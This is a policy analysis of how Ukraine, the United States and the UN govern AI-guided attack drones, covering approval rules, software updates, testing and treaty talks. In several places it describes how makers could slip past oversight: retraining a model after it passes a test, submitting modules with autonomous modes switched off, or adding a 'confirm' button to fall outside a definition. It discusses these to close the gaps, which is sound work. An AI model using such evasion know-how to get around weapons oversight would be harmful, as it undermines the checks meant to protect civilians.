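An image test can measure much rarer errors than a flight test on a range. To show at 95% confidence that a model mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, the ministry would need to test it on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a mistake. At ten minutes each, 3,000 flights would take 500 hours, whereas a computer can process 3,000 pictures in minutes. The ministry could repeat the image test after every update, even for a firm that revises its software weekly. It would still need flight tests to check the camera, the steering and the abort command.

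Small workshops could also afford to take the same test as a successful module firm if the state supplied the images and the computers.

### What happens after training

A drone that has lost its radio link can't send pictures to a server in Kyiv, so its model has to be on board. Trained models must therefore leave the platform, and the three products already used in combat suggest that they do.

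Resolution 310 clearly forbids direct access that would allow anyone to extract, copy, transfer or publish the ministry's content, including images. The rules on AI models are less complete because they restrict transfers abroad but not what a model's maker does with it inside Ukraine. The resolution counts models from the project as military goods, which the ministry needs a permit from the state export control service to export. Asters concludes that transfers abroad remain under export control.

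Neither Asters' summary nor the ministry's announcements state whether a Ukrainian maker needs approval to take a finished model out, whether it may alter the model afterwards or whether it must stop using the model when the agreement ends. The access agreement must set a territory and a period for using the ministry's software, but those limits may not cover a model that the firm trained with the software. The ministry could settle all three points in the agreement.

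Even with strict terms, the ministry would find it hard to track the model. A maker could train a model in Avengers Labs to find armour, pass the test and then retrain it at its own office on a few thousand pictures of lorries. Its drones would then carry a different model from the one that passed. The maker could also use the original model to label frames from its own combat video automatically, creating a private dataset that the state has never checked. To detect retraining, the ministry could store a digital fingerprint of the model that passed, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model on delivered drones, if the maker's encryption let them read it.

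The state knows even less about models that makers train elsewhere. Firms whose engineers work with military units can collect their own video, and anyone can start from a free public model. Many public models were trained on everyday photographs and can distinguish cars, buses and people, so a maker that starts with one may end up with better civilian classes than one that relies on the state's labels. But the maker may also delete those classes to make the software faster.

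Withdrawing a firm's access to shared battlefield data would hurt it only gradually. Its existing drones would keep working, and it could go on selling the model it had already trained. The harm to the firm would grow as Russia changed its camouflage and decoys and competitors retrained on newer footage. A firm with enough footage of its own might hardly be affected.

The ministry would have more power if it required every module with recognition software to pass a test on the secret images before the state bought it, wherever the maker had trained the model. Automatic demand already gives makers a reason to care about the state's measurements, and this test would add a measurement of wrong targets. The requirement would not cover drones that volunteers buy with donations, or modules that a unit's technicians get directly from a maker.

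## The United States: a central directive, faster buying and a supplier's limits

Ukraine has many rules about buying drones, but no public rule on who must approve an autonomous weapon. The United States has had one since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but affects private firms only through what the department may buy from them.

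### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, and semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive includes terminal guidance towards a selected target and "fire and forget" munitions among its examples of semi-autonomy. A drone with NORDA's Underdog module would therefore count as semi-autonomous, even if its pilot could no longer stop it after lock-on.

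Under the directive, a weapon can also be autonomous even when people have approved its mission, a point that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves unclear. The directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific group of targets, but not a model of tank. A long-range drone sent to hit any launcher of a certain type within an area would therefore be autonomous.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before the first approval, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects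 that are not targets. Before the second, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and lawyers must have completed their legal review.

Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets and an operator can stop them;
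- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

An interceptor that picked out attack drones over an American base could fall under the second exemption. Ukraine reportedly has a stricter rule, which requires a person to verify an interceptor's target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

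Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The department's acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, so there should be a record of the decision even for a simple guidance module.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if substantial differences from the approved version in its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings put it outside the approval. Because the comparison is always with the approved version, a firm cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small updates. However, the directive does not say how large a difference must be to count as "substantial". Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption. For example, an American unit could not install software that lets a pilot-guided drone search for its own targets without this approval.

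### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

With both kinds of weapon, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not require a human in the loop, because a commander who chooses the area, time and kind of target may have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon then attacks on its own. The standard is flexible enough to cover both a missile defence system and a small drone, but two officials could interpret it in different and defensible ways.

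Other requirements in the directive are more concrete. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements don't guarantee that a crew can call off every strike, because the directive allows fire-and-forget munitions.

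In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law and define the standard more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the kind of evidence that Ukraine's ranking by combat results appears to lack. But the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the testing office that would check these systems.

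### Whether the 2023 text still applies

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops well enough to justify such a short deadline. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an incident.

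No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage review as current on 23 September. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, although the department may have changed how it applies it without saying so. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

Commentators disagree about how much the directive needs to change. Just Security argued in July that it needs tighter definitions, not an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing that the directive explicitly cover both drones and the software that selects targets and assigns them to drones. Otherwise, a drone that only obeys orders could count as semi-autonomous even when the orders come from software.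 The existing definition of an autonomous weapon could arguably cover such software already, but CSIS says officials still tend to apply it to the drone itself.

### Faster buying under the same rules

On 10 July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", that called for approving hundreds of American products and forming new experimental drone units in each service. Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that the memorandum moves decisions about buying and integrating small drones to lower levels of the forces.

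Hegseth blamed red tape for the shortage of small drones. He was mainly criticising procurement, and Meier's account mentions no waiver of legal review or of Directive 3000.09. The directive's testing rules apply however the department buys a weapon. A unit that can choose its own drone still needs senior approval to field one that selects human targets. But far more people can now buy a weapon without realising that it needs a review.

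Under the memorandum, the department also planned to turn the Blue List, its catalogue of approved drones, components and software, into a digital platform with user ratings, similar to Ukraine's DOT-Chain Defence. The Defense Contract Management Agency was to take over the list in January 2026. Because the list includes components and software, it could give officials a record of approved guidance modules, which are hard to track when units fit them to drones themselves.

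The department has meanwhile been centralising control of its drone programmes. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single direct-reporting manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Like Ukraine's Defence AI Centre, it would have a conflict of interest if it also decided which of those systems were too autonomous to use.

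### Whether reviews can keep pace

The United States reviews the legality of weapons as a matter of policy. It has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not accept that customary law requires such reviews, but it has conducted them since 1974. In the Pentagon, a senior lawyer from the service that wants the weapon normally carries out the review.

Meier thinks this has worked very well but is too slow for drones that soldiers modify in the field. He proposes letting military lawyers at lower levels do the reviews, with help from the experts who do them now, and setting up a procedure for significant modifications. Like Alcala's similar proposal, this would work better for new warheads than for software updates, which a lawyer in the field can't see. Two brigades might also reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

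Wood and Hamilton note that forces have good reason to retrain a model on fresh battlefield data, but that testing the new version can take longer than developing the next one. If testers find a fault only at the end, the firm may have to redo every later version built on the faulty one. Wood and Hamilton would therefore place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review happens during development.

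This makes sense for a contractor with hundreds of engineers. In an industry like Ukraine's, giving every maker of AI-enabled drones its own adviser would take more than 200 advisers, some for firms with fewer than ten staff. One adviser could serve ten small firms, but would then have only half a day a week for each. The proposal also lets each company decide whether to ask for advice, so the careless firms, which need it most, could choose not to.

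Senior review is a narrower bottleneck, because the same few officials have to approve everything. If the department bought 100 designs of small autonomous drone and each had one substantial change every three months, there would be 400 changes a year, each needing approval twice. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to make 800 decisions a year, or more than three every working day, and could hardly study the test results for each. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons currently prevents this, but it will cover a smaller share of drones as more of them choose their own targets.

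The department publishes so little about the reviews that it is difficult to judge how well they have worked since 2025. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) still found the department largely unforthcoming. Although the United States has published much better rules than Ukraine, outsiders can't tell whether senior officials have ever refused a weapon, how long reviews take or how often the deputy secretary grants waivers.

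### What the United States could copy from Brave1

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, asked graduate students at Columbia University to study Ukraine's Brave1 programme. Their report, Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), draws on interviews in both countries and is enthusiastic about the programme. In one of its examples, the Russian drone unit Rubikon had moved to radio frequencies that most Ukrainian jammers near Pokrovsk did not cover. A Ukrainian unit posted an open request on Brave1, and new jammers arrived within a month.

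The students recommend creating a single American marketplace for approved commercial equipment, training soldiers to write useful feedback, and adopting parts of the ePoints system. They found that the American services had set up several overlapping schemes with little coordination, and that money often didn't reach the units that needed equipment.

Some features that make Brave1 work would be hard to copy in the United States. Ukrainian soldiers order equipment and report on it from their own phones, which the report calls structurally incompatible with American rules on classified information. A country under invasion has more reason than one at peace to accept the risk that some of this information leaks. Ukraine also lacked money rather than factories. The report says 60% of its manufacturing capacity sat idle in 2025 for lack of contracts, so new orders could quickly produce more drones.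 An American marketplace would not necessarily have similar spare capacity to draw on.

The largest difference is in the data. Ukraine can rank products by the results of hundreds of thousands of real strikes a year, while American forces in peacetime would have to rely mostly on exercises. Exercises are worse at reproducing an enemy who adapts, but their organisers know exactly what is on the range, an advantage the students' summary does not mention. Organisers can place civilian lorries among the targets and record every drone that picks one, which analysts in Kyiv can't do from a blurred video. An American version of ePoints could therefore deduct points for wrong targets from its first day.

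### The dispute with Anthropic

The American government has been less willing to let suppliers set their own limits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had safeguards in its Pentagon contract against their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to remove these safeguards, and Anthropic refused. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented and coercive. The Pentagon had also decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models.

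In June the White House turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Under its memorandum NSPM-11, national security agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to one year.

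Sources differ on how far this goes. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a ban on suppliers disabling models already in use. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it more broadly, as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording best fits the narrower reading, since a written restriction doesn't give a firm the power to switch anything off. But a firm could try to enforce the restriction in court and so "prevent use". Given this and the policy on lawful use, the broader reading is probably closer to what the administration intends.

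#### Should a supplier set such limits?

The government has a good argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and commanders answer to a chain of command, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's chief executive. NSPM-11 relies heavily on this argument. A supplier that withdrew its model during an operation could also get soldiers killed. CSIS thinks the military should own the software that coordinates drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot take it away.

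The argument for letting suppliers set limits is partly that a developer usually knows better than its customer where its model fails. If it never tested a general-purpose model for choosing targets, it has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The other part is that a clause allowing "any lawful use" offers limited protection. The laws of war still apply, but the main American rule on autonomy is a directive that the department writes itself, can waive and has already been ordered to revise. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore also accepts any uses the department later decides to permit.

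If a firm states before the sale that its model may not select human targets, the government can buy another model or build its own, and nobody in the field is surprised by the limit. A hidden switch that lets the firm stop the model in the middle of a battle is much harder to defend. The government is right to forbid such switches, but that is a weak reason to forbid limits that both sides agreed to in advance.

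However, even a good limit in a contract is a poor substitute for a public rule. It covers only one supplier's product, the two parties can renegotiate it in private, and it lasts only as long as the firm can afford to lose the customer.

#### Why a small maker has less leverage

A firm can hold out if its customer would struggle to replace it. Suppose a state wants a product without a certain safety limit, and each possible supplier independently has the same probability of refusing. The table shows the chance that at least one firm agrees.

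| Firms that could supply it | Each refuses with 90% probability | Each refuses with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% |

With 200 interchangeable firms, the state would probably find a willing supplier even if nearly all of them had strong principles. Real firms also watch each other. When one publicly refuses a contract, others might be encouraged to refuse too, but they also learn that the contract is available.

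Ukrainian makers of small attack drones are close to the bottom row. Many sell similar products at tightly limited profits, and automatic demand would favour a rival whose drone hit more targets. A specialised module maker has somewhat more leverage because its software may work on a dozen brands of drone. But six firms passed the ministry's guidance test in 2026, so a buyer that fell out with one could turn to the other five.

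NSPM-11 would weaken the large AI developers in the same way. It describes dependence on single vendors as a problem and directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several. A firm's limits on how its models are used would then matter only if its competitors adopted similar ones.

Small makers can still limit their weapons through software. If a module's code prevents it from locking on from beyond 500 metres, a crew can't ignore that limit as it could a contract clause, and encryption makes the code hard to rewrite. The maker will probably drop such a limit if buyers prefer a module without it.

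### Who decides each setting

The two countries differ in who decides the six settings that make up a drone's autonomy level. The American column describes the 2023 directive and NSPM-11.

| Setting | United States | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of target | The developer and the service propose them; senior officials approve them for non-exempt autonomous weapons | Mostly the maker, through the data and labels it trains on |
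| Who picks the individual target | An operator, unless senior officials approve otherwise or an exemption applies | A person under declared policy; the maker decides what the software is able to do |
| Distance and time after lock-on | The service must test that the weapon stays within the commander's intentions | The maker, within any limits a unit sets for the mission |
| Calling off a strike | Operators must have clear controls, but fire-and-forget weapons are allowed | The maker; guidelines for crews recommend a way to intervene |
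| Loss of the radio link | No single rule; a weapon that can't keep to its limits must break off or ask for input | The maker; guidelines recommend a safe mode for autonomous systems |
| Changes to the software | The service tests changes, and senior officials review substantial ones to non-exempt weapons | Usually the maker, with no clear duty to report an update |

The United States and Ukraine differ least on the most common AI-guided drone, whose pilot marks the target. Both countries allow it without senior political approval and accept that it may keep flying after losing its link to the pilot. The American service would still have to test it and have a lawyer review it, whereas Ukraine may codify it based on the maker's own documents.

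The two systems differ most on software updates. The White House wrote its ban on unapproved changes mainly to keep suppliers from interfering with systems that troops rely on. The same clause in a Ukrainian contract would require a module maker to tell the Defence Procurement Agency before adding lorries to its list of targets.

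## The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. A treaty would be harder to change than national rules, which Washington and Kyiv can each rewrite on their own. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. The CCW has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

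An expert group open to all of these states follows the same rule. Between 2024 and 2026 its task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty.

### What the draft would require

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems as it stood on 18 December 2025. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It would also bar states from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures.

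The draft would permit other autonomous weapons but regulate them. States should, among other things:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

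At home, states should review each weapon's legality, test it, train its operators and reduce bias in its data. They must also have a way to investigate incidents. If a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, they should review the weapon again. The clause on modifications would matter most to Ukraine, where makers have no clear duty to report an update.

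### How the wording changed in 2026

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Included | Removed | Apparently not restored |
| No manufacture or transfer of autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Included | Included | Removed on 3 September |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Absent | Included | Reportedly removed on the last day |
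| Loss of life as part of the definition | Absent | Absent | Added |

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus, by contrast, is a target only while it carries soldiers, and may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. The ICRC also proposed a ban, missing from the July draft, on autonomous weapons that target people.

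At a meeting in January 2026, some participants complained that the December draft had dropped the wording on predictability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The June draft required a weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the July draft kept this requirement.

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained his latest revision, according to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Armenia wanted the text to address the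 risk of autonomous weapons ending up in the wrong hands. Switzerland called the revision the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions.

More deletions followed the next day, when American and Russian diplomats pushed to remove requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The Washington Post reported this in an investigation, which 谭 (2026) summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

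The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Austria's public statement the following week supports the outline of the newspaper's account. According to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Late deletions therefore almost certainly happened, but Austria did not say who had asked for them.

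The reported deletion of human checks may have been smaller than it sounds. The December draft never required a person to approve each target. Its closest clause called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari found that the June version of this clause could mean either that a person must make the assessment or only that a person must answer for it. If the diplomats removed this clause, they deleted an ambiguous sentence rather than a clear rule, though a later draft may have contained firmer wording. The adopted report still requires human judgement and control, according to In den Bosch's summary.

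### Whether the definition covers a drone after lock-on

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that, under the adopted definition, a lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without intervention from its operator, and the attack can kill. A weapon can meet this definition even if people have chosen the kind of target in advance, but not if they have chosen the specific target or a "specific group of targets". According to the UN's transcript, In den Bosch put on record on 4 September that the people behind the attack must have determined such a group themselves, for example a particular formation. A category within which the weapon makes its own choice does not count.

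The definition therefore excludes a drone with NORDA's Underdog module when its pilot marks a car, even if the link then fails and nobody can call off the strike. It does cover a drone that searches an area for any air defence launcher. The American directive makes almost the same distinction. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones still seem to need a pilot to lock on to the target, so a treaty built on this definition would probably leave them under the ordinary laws of war.

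Ireland called the exception for specific targets a loophole, according to the UN's transcript of an earlier meeting. The longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. Brazil proposed taking the time and circumstances of the attack into account. The definition treats flights with NORDA's early and later modules the same, although a drone travelling at 80 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover the early modules' 400-metre range and 90 seconds to cover the later one's 2,000 metres.

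In den Bosch also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On this reading, a module that offers both pilot lock-on and autonomous search is covered even if crews use only lock-on. A maker could therefore bring thousands of drones under the rules with a single software update that adds autonomous search, possibly without the defence ministry knowing.

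A maker could probably also take a drone out of the definition by adding a "confirm" button, because the pilot would then be intervening, even with only two seconds to look at a blurred picture. Sari raises the related problem that listing three separate functions lets someone argue that a person performed one of them. This is partly why he wanted the group to drop "identify" and keep "select and engage".

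The definition may be too broad when applied to interceptors. Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon designed only to destroy equipment can still kill people, for instance when debris falls on a town. An interceptor that chose which Shahed to attack could therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon, even though the Shahed carries no crew.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in November to decide what to do with the text. They failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November they instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and they will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

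The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. It goes further than the previous mandate because the group is now to write an instrument rather than just elements of one. But it postpones the question that divided the conference, and the same states can still block a treaty in 2028.

In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. By November the group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, though some of these may not be parties. The CCW doesn't decide by simple majority vote, which might have produced a negotiating mandate.

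#### The states that want a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Its supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria added that without a protocol, countries would develop many different national interpretations, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Bangladesh argued that states accept limits on weapons when the limits make them safer, and that if they wait, technology may overtake what they have already agreed.

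#### Russia and the United States

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the conference's preparatory meeting that the laws of war already fully cover autonomous weapons, that autonomy could reduce the harm these weapons do, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Leaving that decision to each state would give a treaty little to regulate. Russia also has a practical interest in the outcome if, as Ukrainian investigators believe, it already lets drones choose their final targets.

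The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Several of the deleted safeguards resemble requirements in its own 2023 directive, so it can hardly think that all of them are unworkable. A more likely reason for its preference is that it can revise or waive a directive but not a treaty.

Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the September report but said the report should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also said nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

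#### Ukraine

Ukraine was not one of the seven states leading the push for a protocol, and it is unclear whether it would accept one. In its 2025 submission on military AI, it listed the lack of a multilateral framework among the dangers. Its declared policy that a human decides on every strike is also close to what treaty supporters want.

Ukraine has reasons to hesitate over a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia could block a treaty under the CCW, stay out of it, or join and break it, while Ukraine's Western partners would probably expect Ukraine to comply. A treaty would also make it harder for Ukraine to relax its policy as recognition software improved, an option that Danylo Tsvyok, the head of its Defence AI Centre, seems to want to keep. On the other hand, although Russia has more people to lose, a war between drones that need no pilots might suit Ukraine less than its officials expect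 if Russia could build more of them.

### What the rules would change for hundreds of makers

Even a binding protocol would place duties on states, not directly on firms such as NORDA, so Ukraine would have to write those duties into its laws, purchasing rules or contracts. According to the event notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told delegates in March that states specify how people and machines work together, and carry out legal reviews, during procurement. Several Ukrainian offices would share this work. The examples below use clauses from the December draft, which states could bring back in the next two years.

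#### Limits on target types

The General Staff is well suited to apply a limit on target types, because it already writes the technical requirements for drone purchases. It could require that software attack only listed kinds of target unless a pilot chooses the target. Makers would have to disclose every class of object their model recognises, which of these the drone can attack by itself, and how often the model mistakes civilian vehicles for each class. They would also have to report any update that added a class.

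The ICRC's stricter version would change much more. Software could still search for tanks and radars, but not for lorries, which become targets only through their use. For the same reason, it normally could not search for oil tanks, which X-Drone has trained its software to find. But if planners had picked a particular oil tank before take-off, the drone would be outside the definition and the limit would not apply.

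#### Limits on duration and area

Commanders would have to set the time and area for each mission, following doctrine from the Unmanned Systems Forces. They can judge which limits are acceptable only if they know how often the software is wrong. Suppose civilian cars pass along a road every ten minutes on average, and a drone's software mistakes 2% of them for targets. If the drone finds no real target, a five-minute search carries about a 1% risk of an attack on a civilian car, and a half-hour search about a 6% risk.

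The maker would also have to state how far off the drone's estimate of its position could be when jammers block satellite navigation. If the error could reach one kilometre, a commander who wanted to keep the drone within a two-kilometre radius would have to program a one-kilometre radius, leaving a quarter of the area to search. The commander would also need to know what the drone does when it reaches the boundary or runs out of time.

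#### Testing

The Ministry of Defence and Brave1 already run common tests of guidance, so they could apply the clause on testing. The December draft calls for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use, while the July draft, as the ICRC describes it, required tests in realistic and variable conditions. The published scenario of Ukraine's 2026 test, with one vehicle and no civilian traffic, would hardly meet the July standard. The testers would need each maker to provide the software version, records of earlier failures and a description of the conditions for which it had trained its model.

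The loss of the wording on predictability and reliability matters most here. Without it, a state has to test a weapon, but the weapon doesn't have to meet any stated standard. A ministry could measure a high rate of false recognition and still buy the module, unless the errors were bad enough to make the weapon unlawful.

None of these offices would necessarily need the source code or training data that Türkiye wants to protect. They could work with error rates, descriptions of the drone's behaviour and notices of changes. The notices would be the hardest to manage. If 200 firms each updated one product a week, and one in 20 updates significantly affected how a drone identifies, selects or engages targets, the state would have to review ten updates a week. A modest staff could do that, but someone would first have to pick those ten out of 200, and only the makers know what each update does.

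## Proposals for governing many small developers

Rules on target types, error rates and software updates would apply to Ukraine's weapons makers only through the state. Governments wrote their existing rules on powerful AI for a few companies that train very large models, so almost none apply to a firm like NORDA Dynamics.

### Why rules for large developers miss drone makers

Among general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. The law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic calculations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also add models below that threshold to the category. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a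 model is general-purpose, and the model must also be able to generate language, images or video.

By a rough calculation, training a drone's recognition model takes far less computation than either threshold. Suppose a small model needs 30 billion operations to process one picture and three times as many to learn from it. Training it with 100 passes through the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs, the defence ministry's platform, would take about 4.5 × 10^19 operations. The lower threshold is about 2,200 times that total, and the higher one about 220,000 times. The model also produces boxes and labels instead of text or images, so it would not count as general-purpose however long its maker trained it. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great many models that sort photographs or count cars.

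Article 2(3) of the Act also excludes systems that firms sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendments kept this wording. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law already governs defence policy.

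Ukraine is outside the EU, but the Act also covers foreign firms that sell in the EU. A Ukrainian module sold only to the Danish army would fall under the exclusion. The same module might lose it if a police force bought it to follow cars, because the exclusion depends on the word "exclusively". Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, warns that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice.

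Voluntary commitments reach even fewer firms. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nearly all of them develop large general-purpose models, and none is a Ukrainian drone maker.

What the software does would be a better trigger for oversight. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose two criteria. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentified targets, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. A module that only outlines lorries for a pilot would meet both. Still, the American directive treats it as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, and the UN group's definition leaves it out. Software that follows a marked patch of the picture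 without a learned model would fail the first criterion.

Five proposals fit small makers better than the rules for large developers do. Only the proposal for tamper-evident logs has a detailed published design. The other four are partly or wholly inferences from the Ukrainian cases.

### Approving guidance modules instead of whole drones

The defence ministry could approve each guidance module and its software once, then briefly check that the module works on each drone. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 47 experts on non-military drones, supports the general idea. The experts considered traditional testing infeasible for millions of drones whose AI models keep changing. They recommended verifying critical subsystems, using evidence about the parts to assess the whole drone, and monitoring drones in use. Applying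 these recommendations to Ukrainian modules is an inference.

Testing each module fully once, then briefly checking it on each drone model, could take far less time than fully testing every combination. Suppose 10 modules each fit 40 models of drone, and a full test takes one team ten working days. Fully testing all 400 combinations would take 4,000 working days. Fully testing the 10 modules would take 100 days, and a half-day check of each combination would add 200, for a total of 300.

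A maker could most easily avoid such an approval by building the guidance software into the drone instead of selling a separate module, so the ministry would have to approve the software wherever it runs. A maker could also submit a module with its autonomous mode switched off. Lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that a person otherwise controls remotely (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*). Some American weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The ministry should test the most autonomous mode the software contains, even if the maker promises not to enable it.

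Approving drones part by part is least reliable when they act as a group. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a report that Ukrainian forces have for much of the past year used software that lets several drones coordinate strikes with limited human oversight. Butler and colleagues warn that groups can fail in ways that nobody could predict from studying one aircraft. An approval could limit how many drones a unit may use as a group with the module, but no published trial shows how to set that limit. The experts expect the methods for certifying drones part by part to take four to six years to develop. Ukraine could start much sooner with simple tests of recognition and the abort command.

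### Re-testing after each software update

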